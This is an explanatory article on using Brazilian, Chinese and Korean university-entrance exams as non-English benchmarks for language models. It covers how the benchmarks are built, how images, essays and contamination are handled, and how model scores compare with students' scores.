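# National university-entrance exams as tests of language models outside English

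## What are national entrance exams, and why are they given to language models?

A national university-entrance exam is a standardised test that students take at or near the end of secondary school, and universities use the results to choose among applicants. Brazil's ENEM, China's gaokao and South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) are three of the largest. Researchers also give these exams to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Most tests of language models are in English. These exams give researchers long, carefully written tests in other languages, with answer keys and results from many students to compare with the models'.

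### Three national exams

ENEM stands for Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio, the national secondary-school exam. Brazil created it to assess the quality of secondary schooling and later began using it for admissions. *Enem 2026* (Leite, 2026) explains that candidates now use their scores to compete for places at public universities through a system called Sisu, for scholarships through Prouni and for student loans through Fies. Some Portuguese universities also accept the scores, according to Inep, the education ministry's research institute, which runs the exam.

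The rules for the latest ENEM (Inep, 2026) require an essay in Portuguese and 180 multiple-choice items over two Sundays. An item is one question with its answer options and official answer, and every ENEM item has five options.

| Day | Area | Subjects | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Languages | Portuguese, literature, English or Spanish, arts, physical education, information technology | 45 |
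| 1 | Human sciences | History, geography, philosophy, sociology | 45 |
| 2 | Natural sciences | Chemistry, physics, biology | 45 |
| 2 | Mathematics | Mathematics | 45 |

Two people mark each essay independently, giving up to 200 points for each of five competences, so the maximum is 1,000. If their totals differ by more than 100 points, or their marks on any one competence by more than 80, a third marker reads the essay.

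Diario de Pernambuco's *Enem 2026* (2026) reports 5,051,345 confirmed registrations for the 2026 exam. About a million of these were from people who were not finishing school that year and had registered only for practice. *Enem 2026 tem 32% de abstenção e maior índice desde pandemia* (Emerenciano, 2026) reports that 32% of registrants missed the first day. The government attributed the rise in absences to its new practice of registering public-school students automatically.

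ENEM is one of several ways into a Brazilian university. Universities have the legal right to set their own selection rules, and many hold a vestibular, an entrance exam for one university or a small group of them. FUVEST is the exam for the University of São Paulo (USP), and the State University of Campinas (UNICAMP) has its own. ITA and IME, two engineering schools that belong to the armed forces, set notoriously hard exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A vestibular typically has a multiple-choice stage followed by a stage of written answers, and researchers mostly use the multiple-choice questions. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of models trained on Portuguese text, uses 86 questions from the 2023 USP and UNICAMP exams alongside that year's ENEM.

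China's gaokao takes place each June, and more than 13 million people registered for it in 2025. The education ministry's exam authority writes several versions of the papers, and Beijing, Shanghai and a few other places write some of their own. Every candidate takes Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, usually English, each worth 150 points. In most provinces, candidates also take either physics or history, plus two subjects from chemistry, biology, geography and politics, for a total of 750 points. Much of the exam requires written answers, including an essay in the Chinese paper and full worked solutions in mathematics, so a benchmark that keeps only the multiple-choice questions leaves out far more of the gaokao than of ENEM.

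South Korea holds the CSAT, or Suneung, on a single Thursday in November. The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026) reports that 551,864 people applied for the exam of 19 November 2026. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE, 한국교육과정평가원) writes the papers. Its notice for a June mock exam of the same design, *2027학년도 대학수학능력시험 6월 모의평가 실시* (2026), sets out the format. Korean has 45 items, mathematics 30, and English 45, of which 17 test listening. Korean history, the only compulsory section, has 20. Candidates can also take up to two subjects from social studies and science, or from a vocational list, with 20 items each. They can add a second foreign language or classical Chinese, which has 30 items. All items have five options except for nine in mathematics, where the student writes a number, and there is no essay.

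The CSAT is named after the academic year that follows it, so the "2026 CSAT" is the exam of November 2025. Regular admissions, the route in which the CSAT counts most, make up only 19.7% of 345,717 places, according to the Asia Business Daily's *2027 University Admissions Announced*, but many of the early-admission routes also require a minimum CSAT grade.

### How a model answers a paper

Before a language model can answer a printed exam, someone has to convert it into a form the model can process. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025), six annotators and a reviewer did this by hand. They typed out the items, wrote the formulas in LaTeX (a standard notation for mathematics), preserved tables and boxed passages with simple markup, and cropped the diagrams into separate image files. The models received 46 items rather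 than the 30 a student answers, because they were given all three electives and a student chooses one.

A prompt is the text that a model receives. In *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, Nunes, Primi and colleagues (2023) tested models from OpenAI. Each prompt included an ENEM item's introductory passage, question and five options. One item from 2009 has a passage on how carbon moves between the earth, the oceans and the air, then asks how using fossil fuels affects that cycle. The correct option is D, an increase in the carbon in the atmosphere. A model might give only the letter, the letter followed by the option's text, or "Alternative D," so the researchers wrote text-matching rules to extract the letter, which they could then compare with the official key.

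That was their simplest set-up, a zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved examples. They also tried a few-shot prompt, which put three solved items before the new one, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which included explanations with the solved items and required the model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Newer reasoning models don't need that instruction because their developers train them to reason at length before answering. The set-up can affect scores. Almeida and colleagues, for example, supplied three solved items as plain text rather than as a conversation because their own models did slightly better that way.

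The usual result is accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly, with each item counting equally:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ total items

Random guessing among five options scores 20% on average, so a score of 30% on ENEM demonstrates little ability. One exam paper is also a small sample of the questions examiners might have asked. For a model that answers 80% of 180 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 180), or about 3 percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model on a single paper could easily be luck.

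Students' scores on both exams depend on which questions they answer correctly, not only on how many. CSAT mathematics questions are worth two, three or four points depending on difficulty, so a model that misses only the hardest ones gets a smaller share of the points than of the questions. Inep scores the multiple-choice part of ENEM with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from which questions a person gets right and the properties of each question.

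### Why researchers use them

Most exam studies are written with one English-language test in mind, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, with roughly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Researchers often translate it to test models in other languages. A model can then answer the same question in many languages, so any difference in accuracy has something to do with language. But translation can introduce errors, and it doesn't adapt the content to another country, so a Portuguese version still contains questions about American law.

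An entrance exam is a native benchmark, meaning that it was written in the language it is given in. This seems to matter for some questions and not others, and an exam's total score combines both kinds. Two items from the 2022 ENEM, which Nunes and colleagues used as solved examples, illustrate the difference. One quotes an opinion column about impatience in love and asks which feature of the writing makes it informal. The options concern tone, syntax and figures of speech in Portuguese, so a translator would have to rewrite half of the question. The other asks which of five swimming pools, all holding 90,000 litres, needs the least tiling. The answer is the pool 2 metres deep, 5 wide and 9 long, with 45 square metres of floor and 56 of wall, whatever language the question is in.

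Exams also come with more expert labour than most research groups could pay for. Around 500 writers and reviewers spent some 40 days in isolation to produce the November 2026 CSAT, according to The Korea Times' *CSAT exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation for security* (2026). They could not leave the site or use phones, could go online only to look up reference material, and had to write a complete spare exam in case an emergency forced a postponement. KICE asks them to avoid overly tricky questions but still separate the top scorers. Examiners aim the difficulty at the range of ability among eighteen-year-olds, so an exam that separates students well may not separate two models that both get nearly everything right.

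Exam boards publish official answers, and people with a lot at stake check them. For the June 2026 mock exam, KICE accepted objections to questions and answers for four days and reviewed them for another nine before announcing the final key. Inep publishes the ENEM key within ten working days of the second Sunday of the exam. Exam boards occasionally annul faulty items, which Almeida and colleagues leave out.

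National exams also help with contamination, a problem in which a public test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, because exam boards write a new paper each year. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its accuracy score doesn't show the difference. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Pyeon and colleagues point out, a model may also have trained on paraphrases or close variants. Nunes and colleagues, for example, used the ENEM that students sat in November 2022 to test models trained on data up to September 2021.

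Whether an exam is new to a model, though, depends on when the model's training data ends. Almeida and colleagues chose exams from after mid-2023, when the training data for their own models ended, but compared those models with GPT-4 Turbo, whose data ran to December 2023. That was a month after that year's ENEM, so GPT-4 Turbo may have been trained on the exam. Some items are also not new on exam day, because Inep tries them out on students in advance to measure their difficulty. This makes ENEM unusually informative for researchers but a little less secret than the CSAT. In 2025, items similar to that year's ENEM questions circulated on social networks, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Enem 2026* (2026).

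The last reason to use these exams is that a model's score can be compared with students' scores. An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how candidates did on the same questions. Brazil is especially useful here because Inep releases individual candidates' anonymised answers and the statistical difficulty of the items. Any comparison still depends on which candidates are included. Around a fifth of those who registered for the 2026 ENEM could not use their score to enter a university, and presumably some of them prepared less. Conditions also differ, since students have 300 minutes for 90 items on the second day, while a model usually has no time limit.

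### The first attempts

The practice is older than today's chatbots. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project under the mathematician Noriko Arai. The team aimed to pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, commonly called Todai, by 2021. Applicants first sat a national, mostly multiple-choice test and then the university's own written papers, and the project worked on mock versions of both. Despite its name, the project mainly built software, with a different program for each subject. The mathematics program converted a problem into formulas and solved them with computer algebra. The history programs searched textbooks and other sources for text that supported or contradicted each option.

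On a mock of the national test the system scored 511 points out of 950 in 2015 and 525 in 2016. Japanese schools usually convert such totals into a deviation score:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The system scored 57.1 in 2016, better than about three-quarters of candidates if the scores follow a bell curve. Many Japanese universities would have admitted an applicant with that score, but the University of Tokyo would not, and the team set aside its original goal that year. The system had done well in world history but was about average in written English and Japanese, which depend more on reading. In 2019, researchers from the project and the telecommunications company NTT used a pretrained language model, an early relative of current systems, to score 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the national test.

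In Brazil, Igor Cataneo Silveira and Denis Deratani Mauá of the University of São Paulo proposed ENEM as a guiding test for artificial intelligence in 2017. Their collection eventually held 1,754 items from the 2009 to 2017 exams, each labelled with the kind of knowledge it required, but they attempted only the purely textual items. Their first solver looked for the option that best matched relevant documents. In 2018 they added word embeddings, which represent related words as similar lists of numbers, and WordNet, a database of synonyms and other links between words. They also combined several weak solvers into one. These versions beat the 2017 solver and scored between 26% and 29%, compared with 20% for guessing. In 2023, Nunes and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 87% on the 2022 exam.

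Arai concluded from the Japanese result that a machine could outscore most students without understanding what it read. Her point applies beyond her own system, because anyone who reports a model's exam score assumes that the score means the same thing for a model as for a student. A student's score is good evidence of broader ability. Someone who gets 40 of the 45 ENEM mathematics items right has almost certainly spent years on school mathematics, and can probably handle topics the exam omitted, explain a solution to a classmate and follow a first-year lecture. Universities want those abilities and use the 45 items as a proxy for them.

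A language model arrives at its answers differently from a student. Its training data may have included the exam question and the answer. It may solve a hard calculus problem and then misread a bar chart that a weak student would read easily. A model and a student who both score 80% can therefore have very similar abilities or almost none in common. Finding out which requires separate tests of which questions the model gets wrong and what happens to its answers when the language of the question changes.

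## Which subjects do exam benchmarks cover, and what do they leave out?

Exam benchmarks cover nearly every school subject, but usually only the questions that can be written in plain text and answered by multiple choice. Researchers often drop questions with pictures because many models can't process them, and essays because they are hard to mark. These choices affect some subjects much more than others, so two benchmarks built from the same exams can test rather different things.

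### Building Alvorada-Bench

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) contains 4,515 multiple-choice items from 126 exam sessions of ENEM, FUVEST, UNICAMP, ITA and IME. Each exam came as a PDF with an official answer key. One item from ITA's 2018 exam describes a 390-gram sample of calcium sulfite, 25% of which is impurities, reacting with hydrochloric acid at a given temperature and pressure. The candidate must calculate how many litres of sulfur dioxide form.

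A program extracts the text of the whole exam from the PDF and splits it into items using regular features of the layout, such as sequential question numbers and options labelled A to E (A to D at UNICAMP). An automatic step then pairs the calcium sulfite item with its official answer, B (30.0 litres). Next, a language model checks the items in batches and removes any that need a graph, diagram, map or geometric figure. The calcium sulfite item stays because its text contains everything a candidate needs.

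The last step is to clean up formatting and check that mathematical notation and chemical formulas are intact. If a superscript is lost, 2³ becomes 23, and the official answer no longer fits the question the model receives.

| Exam | Years | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | 2010–2024 | 1,629 | 36.1% |
| FUVEST | 1981–2025 | 1,303 | 28.9% |
| ITA | 2008–2024 | 720 | 15.9% |
| UNICAMP | 2011–2025 | 716 | 15.9% |
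| IME | 2017–2023 | 147 | 3.3% |

Godoy does not report the error rate of the language model's filter or how many items it removed. The regular ENEM exams from 2010 to 2024 had 2,700 multiple-choice items, so the 1,629 in the collection are at most 60% of the total. Some of the missing items may come from exam days that Godoy did not collect.

Splitting exam papers into individual questions may also become harder. In 2025 ENEM introduced testlets, groups of questions that share a text or other material, and Guia do Estudante (2026) reports that they appeared in more areas of the 2026 exam. A program that splits the paper at every question number could attach the shared text to only the first question in the group.

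Alvorada-Bench has 1,667 items in natural sciences (36.9%), 1,275 in human sciences (28.2%), 814 in languages (18.0%) and 759 in mathematics (16.8%). On ENEM, each of these areas makes up a quarter of the multiple-choice items. This difference affects overall accuracy. A model that answers 60% of mathematics items and 95% of all other items correctly would score 86% with ENEM's balance of subjects and 89% with Alvorada-Bench's.

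### What disappears with the pictures

*BLUEX* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of an exam a text-only benchmark can leave out. It contains 1,095 multiple-choice questions from the USP and UNICAMP exams of 2018 to 2023. Scripts extracted the questions, and people then corrected the errors and labelled each question by subject and by the abilities it required. Almeida and colleagues tested models that could process only text, so they excluded every question with an image, which left 638.

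| Subject | All items | Items without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 108 | 30 | 28% |
| Geography | 106 | 38 | 36% |
| English | 98 | 45 | 46% |
| Physics | 124 | 62 | 50% |
| Biology | 110 | 58 | 53% |
| Multidisciplinary | 89 | 54 | 61% |
| Mathematics | 158 | 100 | 63% |
| History | 123 | 101 | 82% |
| Portuguese | 174 | 145 | 83% |
| Philosophy | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Excluding questions that depend on images removes the maps and charts from geography and most of the questions about drawn molecules and apparatus from chemistry. English also loses surprisingly many questions, probably because examiners often use cartoons and advertisements. Mathematics keeps more than might be expected, but the lost questions are probably on geometry and graph-reading, which leaves a test of algebra and word problems. Portuguese and history together grow from 27% of the collection to 39%.

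The ability labels show a similar shift. Items that require mathematical reasoning, in any subject, fall from 383 to 188. This favours a model that is good at reading but bad at calculation, as GPT-4 was at the time. It answered 75% of the 638 remaining items correctly, but only 45% of those that required mathematical reasoning. The change also complicates comparisons with students, because the student figures include the picture items. Candidates averaged 52% on these exams and needed about 86% to enter medicine, the most competitive course.

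Annotators judged that only 363 of the 457 items with images required the candidate to understand the image, so the other 94 did not need to be excluded. Godoy's filter is narrower in principle because it targets items that need visual interpretation, but it relies on a language model to identify them.

ENEM depends less on pictures than the USP and UNICAMP exams. In both the 2022 and 2023 exams, 44 of the 179 valid questions needed an image, according to Pires, Almeida and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams*. The mathematics paper had 12 of these questions in 2022 and 19 in 2023, so excluding them would have removed 27% of the paper in 2022 and 43% in 2023. Pires and colleagues report that an earlier study by Nunes and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored 87% on the 2022 exam, had filtered out nearly half of the questions.

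To see how filtering can affect a score, suppose two models take a 45-item paper on which 15 items need a figure, as on the 2022 ENEM natural sciences paper.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 text items | 27 correct (90%) | 24 correct (80%) |
| 15 figure items | 8 correct (53%) | 12 correct (80%) |
| Full paper, 45 items | 35 correct (78%) | 36 correct (80%) |
| After removing figure items | 27 of 30 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

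Model B is slightly ahead on the full paper, but removing the figures puts model A ten points in front. The full score is a weighted average:

full accuracy = (30 ÷ 45) × text accuracy + (15 ÷ 45) × figure accuracy

Removing the items with figures raises the score of any model that does worse on them than on text-only items. With fewer items, the score is also less precise. For a model that answers 80% of items correctly, the standard error rises from 6.0 percentage points on 45 items to 7.3 on 30.

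### Captions and images

Brazil's ENEM offers an unusually good way to include picture questions when testing models that process only text. Blind candidates can take the exam with a trained reader, who works from a booklet with written descriptions of the images, tables and chemical equations. Inep also offers a version for screen-reading software. The descriptions have to give candidates enough information to answer, so they can replace the images in a text-only test.

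Pires and colleagues used the booklet to test GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, an early OpenAI model that could take images as input. They gave it each exam in three versions: without images, with the images in their original places, and with the official captions instead. To prepare the captions, they replaced instructions meant for reading aloud, such as "open quotation marks", with ordinary punctuation and turned spelled-out formulas back into symbols. They reused Nunes and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts, with three solved items. These were the results for the 2023 exam, which candidates sat after the model's training data ended:

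| Area | Items (needing an image) | No images | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 45 (6) | 84.4% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Human sciences | 45 (6) | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural sciences | 45 (13) | 86.7% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| Mathematics | 44 (19) | 54.5% | 65.9% | 75.0% |
| Total | 179 (44) | 80.4% | 86.0% | 89.9% |

The model answered seven more items correctly with captions than with images in 2023, and three more in 2022, when it scored 81.0% with captions and 79.3% with images. Pires and colleagues concluded that the model could handle images better. But captions may also make the questions easier. Someone looking at a bar chart has to find the right bar and read its height, whereas a caption can give the number.

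In natural sciences, the model answered 39 of 45 items correctly without images. According to the labels, only 32 of the items could be answered from the text alone, so the model got at least seven of the other 13 right without seeing the image. Random guessing would get two or three of those 13. The wording of the questions and options evidently provides many clues to the answers, so a correct answer to a picture item does not always show that a model understood the picture.

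Captions helped weaker models less. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which processes only text, improved from 71.5% to 73.7% on the 2023 exam and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the 2022 exam when given captions, but its natural sciences score fell in both years.

Most exams have no official image captions. In their report on Sabiá-2, Almeida and colleagues used Inep's captions for ENEM but deleted the USP and UNICAMP items that needed an image. Their university-admissions results therefore combine one nearly complete multiple-choice exam with two partial ones.

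Machine-written captions are one way around this. In *BLUEX Revisited*, Santos, Bonás and Almeida (2025) extended BLUEX to the 2025 exams, for a total of 1,422 items, 610 of them with images. They had GPT-4o write two Portuguese captions for every image, a "blind" caption from the image alone and a "context" caption from the image, question and options. Context captions were about half as long, because GPT-4o could leave out irrelevant details. The table gives results for four of the 18 models they tested.

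| Model | Items without images | Image items, no caption | Image items, blind caption | Image items, context caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-3 | 85.2% | 61.6% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1% | 66.8% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 54.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

A model that writes a context caption has seen the question, so it might include the answer. Blind captions, which serve as a check, gave very similar scores, so this probably didn't happen much. Captions raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on image items by about seven points, but it remained ten points lower than on the other items. The image items may be harder in themselves, or the captions may omit something important. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because none of the models received the original images.

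The choice of items changed the ranking of the models, much as in the example above. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, beat GPT-4o by 4.5 points on items without images but scored lower than GPT-4o on image items with captions. GPT-4o had written those captions, which may have given it some advantage, but it also scored higher on image items without them.

Current leading models accept images directly, and the 2023 finding that captions work better applies to an early preview of that technology. Ahmed, Younes and colleagues (2025), in *MSA at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning*, combined text recognition with image-capable models and won the multilingual track of a contest on visual exam questions with 81.4% accuracy. Captions are still useful for comparing such models with text-only ones on equal terms, but the benchmark then tests reasoning about a description and doesn't measure how well a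 model interprets images.

### Essays, written answers and listening

The usual benchmarks leave out ENEM's essay, the only part of the exam in which a candidate has to write Portuguese at length. A model could answer every multiple-choice item correctly by producing only 180 letters, so its score would be evidence that it can read Portuguese but not that it can write it. Almeida and colleagues explain in the Sabiá-2 report that they used only multiple-choice questions to avoid the subjectivity and bias of a human or AI marker.

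The second stage of a vestibular requires written answers that are short enough to check against an official solution. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) collects 395 such questions from the USP and UNICAMP exams of 2022 to 2025, divided into 919 subquestions. It leaves out the essays, and it excludes 39 subquestions from the evaluation because their official answers include a picture. More than half of the questions (55.7%) have images, which it replaces with machine-written context captions.

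A Brazilian language model, Sabiá-4, marked the answers. It broke each official answer into separate points, then checked which of them a response contained. One subquestion is about the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, in muscle contraction. The official answer has three points: ATP supplies energy, the energy lets the cross-bridges between two proteins detach, and the proteins are actin and myosin. A response that omits only the detachment contains two of the three points and scores 6.67 out of 10.

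Sabiá-4's marking is reasonably reliable. On a sample of 200 points, it agreed with one human reviewer 89.5% of the time and with another 87.0%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. When it erred, it was usually too lenient. Sabiá-4 was also one of the 21 models under test, and some of the researchers work for its developer, though they found no sign that it favoured any family of models. A bigger limitation is that most of the points concern content. A clumsy answer with all the right facts can get full marks, so even this benchmark is a weak test of the quality of a model's Portuguese.

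Models scored between 4.18 and 9.10 out of 10. On average, they scored 7.69 on questions with images and 8.23 on those without, even though every image came with a caption tailored to the question.

ENEM has no listening or speaking test, so text-only benchmarks omit no such items. Researchers can leave out the CSAT's English listening items or give the model a transcript, but with a transcript the items test reading rather than listening.

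### Annulled items

Excluding annulled items usually removes only one or two questions per paper from a benchmark, but the reason for the annulment matters. Correio Braziliense's *Questão de matemática do Enem é anulada; veja o que acontece agora* (2026) reports that Inep annulled a 2026 mathematics item about a football championship because of a mathematical flaw. According to Veja São Paulo (2026), the numbers of goals scored and conceded did not match. They should have been equal, since every goal one team scores is conceded by another. No option could be correct, so removing the item improves the benchmark. It also removes a chance to see whether a model would notice the mistake, although an answer key could not give credit for noticing it.

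The three items annulled in 2025 had no such flaw. According to O Popular, the education ministry withdrew them because a medical student had leaked almost identical questions on YouTube. They were unfair to candidates who hadn't seen the video, but they would still be good questions for a model whose training data predates it.

### Local knowledge

The items that remain after this filtering differ in how much they depend on the country where they were written. Some require knowledge of its literature, history, geography or law. A 2019 FUVEST item in Alvorada-Bench requires candidates to choose the option that lists only correct characteristics of *Heart, Head and Stomach*, a novel by Camilo Castelo Branco. The question quotes nothing from the novel, so candidates have to know it already. Castelo Branco was Portuguese, so the item tests knowledge of what Brazilian schools teach more than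 knowledge of Brazil itself.

Other items, like ENEM's swimming-pool question, could appear on an exam anywhere. A 2020 IME item concerns 100 angles in an arithmetic progression, a sequence that rises by equal steps. The 11th, 26th, 75th and 90th angles add up to π/4, and the candidate has to find the sine of the sum of all 100. The 11th and 90th angles have the same sum as the 26th and 75th, and as the first and last, so each pair adds up to π/8. The sequence contains 50 such pairs, for a total of 25π/4, and the sine of that is √2/2.

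An item can have a Brazilian setting without testing knowledge of Brazil. The annulled football question, for example, needed only arithmetic. The BLUEX annotators accordingly labelled items by the knowledge they required, and marked 132 of the 1,095 as needing knowledge specific to Brazil. Removing items with images left 89 of these, a higher proportion than for items in general.

LLaMA 7B, a small general-purpose model, correctly answered 25% of the items labelled as requiring Brazilian knowledge, about the same as guessing. Sabiá 7B, which was trained further on Portuguese text, answered 55% correctly. Both models scored about 25% on items that required mathematical reasoning. Almeida and colleagues concluded that the extra training had given Sabiá more regional knowledge. That is plausible, but accuracy on the whole benchmark also rose, from 26% to 47%, so part of the improvement on Brazilian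 items may come from reading Portuguese better.

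## How well do models do on exams in Portuguese?

By August 2025 the best language models correctly answered about 95% of text-only questions on Brazil's entrance exams. In early 2023 the leading model was already strong in history, geography and languages but weak in mathematics. Most of the later improvement came in mathematics and science, apparently because models began to work through a problem before choosing an answer. Further training on Portuguese text also raised scores, though how much depended on the model and the exam.

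These scores all come from exams in Brazilian Portuguese. Portugal has its own exams, one for each subject, in European Portuguese, which differs in vocabulary and in some spelling and grammar. A model's ENEM score is only indirect evidence of how it would do on Portugal's exams, especially in literature and history.

### GPT-4 on the 2022 exam

Nunes and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87% on the 2022 ENEM, but the score depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows how many items GPT-4 answered correctly with no solved examples, with three, and with three that included written explanations.

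| Area | Items | No examples | Three examples | Three examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 33 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Human sciences | 37 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Natural sciences | 26 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 22 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 118 | 94 (79.7%) | 95 (80.5%) | 103 (87.3%) |

Adding explanations produced eight more correct answers, five in mathematics and three in natural sciences. The totals in the other two areas did not change. The explanations probably helped because a language model writes its reply one piece at a time, so if the reply has to begin with a letter from A to E, the model must choose before it has calculated anything. In the solved swimming-pool item, the explanation works out the tiled area of all five designs before it names the smallest, and GPT-4 could follow the same pattern on new items.

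Explanations didn't help every model. With them, GPT-3.5 Turbo got four more items right in mathematics and two more in human sciences, but four fewer in languages and five fewer in natural sciences, so its total fell from 90 to 87.

The 87% score covers 118 of the exam's 180 items, because Nunes and colleagues removed those they judged to need an image. A stricter filter, which also removed items involving calculations or chemical symbols, left 88. The later study of GPT-4's vision describes the filtering as removing nearly half of the questions, which probably refers to this stricter filter. The mathematics score of 73% is also imprecise, because it is based on 16 correct answers out of 22 and has a standard error of more than nine percentage points.

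Nunes and colleagues also applied the stricter filter to the exams from 2009 to 2017, which left 916 items. With no solved examples, GPT-4 averaged 94.6% on these older exams and scored 90.9% on the 2022 exam. They suspected that GPT-4 had memorised some of the older answers. The drop of 3.7 points is weak evidence of this by itself, because it is little more than one standard error for an 88-item test. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on the 2022 exam (86.4%) than on the older ones (81.3%), which makes it less likely that GPT-4's score fell because the 2022 questions were harder.

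### Twenty models on five exams

In August 2025 Godoy tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on Alvorada-Bench, the collection of 4,515 text-only items from ENEM and four vestibulares. Each model answered every item three times, once for each of three prompts, for a total of 270,900 answers. These are the overall results for eight of the models:

| Model | Developer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
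| o3 Pro | OpenAI | 94.6% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | OpenAI | 60.5% |

With this many items, the standard error for o3 Pro is about a third of a percentage point, so most of these differences are not due to chance. The main division is between the eight reasoning models (OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek Reasoner), which average 91%, and the other twelve, which average 75%. The best available score rose by 21 points between the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and that of o3 Pro in June 2025.

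The exams also differ considerably in difficulty for models:

| Exam | Mean accuracy of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| ENEM | 86.2% |
| UNICAMP | 86.1% |
| FUVEST | 82.1% |
| ITA | 68.1% |
| IME | 61.4% |

Scores are 18 to 25 points lower on the two engineering exams than on ENEM, partly because those exams focus on mathematics and science and partly because their questions are harder within each subject. UNICAMP's questions have four options, so guessing succeeds slightly more often. IME's score is the least precise because it is based on only 147 questions.

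The 20 models averaged 93.9% in human sciences, 90.8% in English and 62.7% in mathematics. *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Taschetto and Fileto, 2025) also found that mathematics was the hardest ENEM area for models, as it is for students. The best reasoning models now do almost as well in mathematics as in other subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.8% in mathematics, less than a point below its overall accuracy, and DeepSeek Reasoner scored 93.7%. Both scored more than 48 points higher than the weakest models. In natural sciences, o3 scored 94.5%, compared with 70.4% for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024.

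Godoy also had the models label each question by the kind of thinking it needed. They averaged about 92% on questions they labelled as remembering or understanding and 69.7% on those they labelled as applying. On the applying questions, GPT-4.1 Nano scored 39.8% and o3 Pro 97.6%, though these scores may cover quite different sets of questions because each model chose its own labels. Still, the pattern matches the one for mathematics, where weaker models usually get the formula right but make mistakes when applying it.

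### Room to work

Part of the advantage of reasoning models comes from how Godoy collected the answers. All three prompts told the models to reply with only a short record in JSON, a format for structured data. The record contained the chosen letter, ratings of confidence and difficulty, and the label for the kind of thinking.

The requirement to answer immediately hardly affects a reasoning model, which does its working before it produces the visible reply. Other models had no room to work through a question, even when the chain-of-thought prompt told them to break it down and eliminate wrong options. Anthropic's newer models can reason at length if a developer turns that feature on, but Godoy does not report using it.

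This probably explains why the choice of prompt made so little difference. One prompt gave only the question and the required format, another told the model to act as a Brazilian student who had excelled in these exams, and the third was the chain-of-thought prompt. A model's scores usually varied by less than one percentage point across the three, and by 1.6 points at most. Godoy's conclusion that prompt wording hardly matters for the best reasoning models seems right. But none of the prompts let the other models write out their working, which had helped GPT-4 in 2023.

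In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024) limited GPT-4's reply to a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-4 answered 23% of the mathematics items on the 2022 ENEM correctly, or about 10 out of 44. When Nunes and colleagues had let it write out its work, it answered 16 out of 22 items from the same exam correctly. The single-token result alone would suggest that GPT-4 could barely do better than guessing at school mathematics.

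DeepSeek's two models offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison in Alvorada-Bench, because both are built on the same base model. The reasoning model scored 13.6 points higher overall. Part of that gap comes from its training to reason, and part from Godoy not letting the other model, DeepSeek Chat, write out its working. DeepSeek Chat would probably still have scored lower if it had been allowed to, but by a smaller margin.

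### The student baseline

Godoy concludes from a comparison on ENEM 2024 that models now outperform Brazilian students. o3 answered every question in the languages area correctly and scored at least 94% in each of the other areas. Even GPT-4.1 Nano matched or outperformed the students in every area except mathematics.

However, the student figures cannot be for ENEM 2024. Godoy took them from Locatelli and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its conference proceedings on 16 October 2024, before candidates sat that year's exam in November. Locatelli and colleagues used student data from the 2022 exam, so the models and students being compared answered different exams. The student figures also include questions with images, which Alvorada-Bench leaves out.

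There is a further problem with the figures themselves. Locatelli and colleagues divided students into eight socioeconomic levels and reported what they call the average percentage of correct answers for each:

| Area | Items | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 50 | 68% | 90% |
| Human sciences | 45 | 66% | 88% |
| Natural sciences | 45 | 24% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 44 | 27% | 68% |

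These figures are probably not averages, because every one of them, at all eight levels, corresponds to a whole number of items once the decimals are cut off. In languages, for example, 68% is 34 items out of 50 and 90% is 45. Averages over very large numbers of candidates would not all match whole numbers of items. Each candidate also answers only 45 of the 50 languages items, since the 50 include both the English and the Spanish questions.

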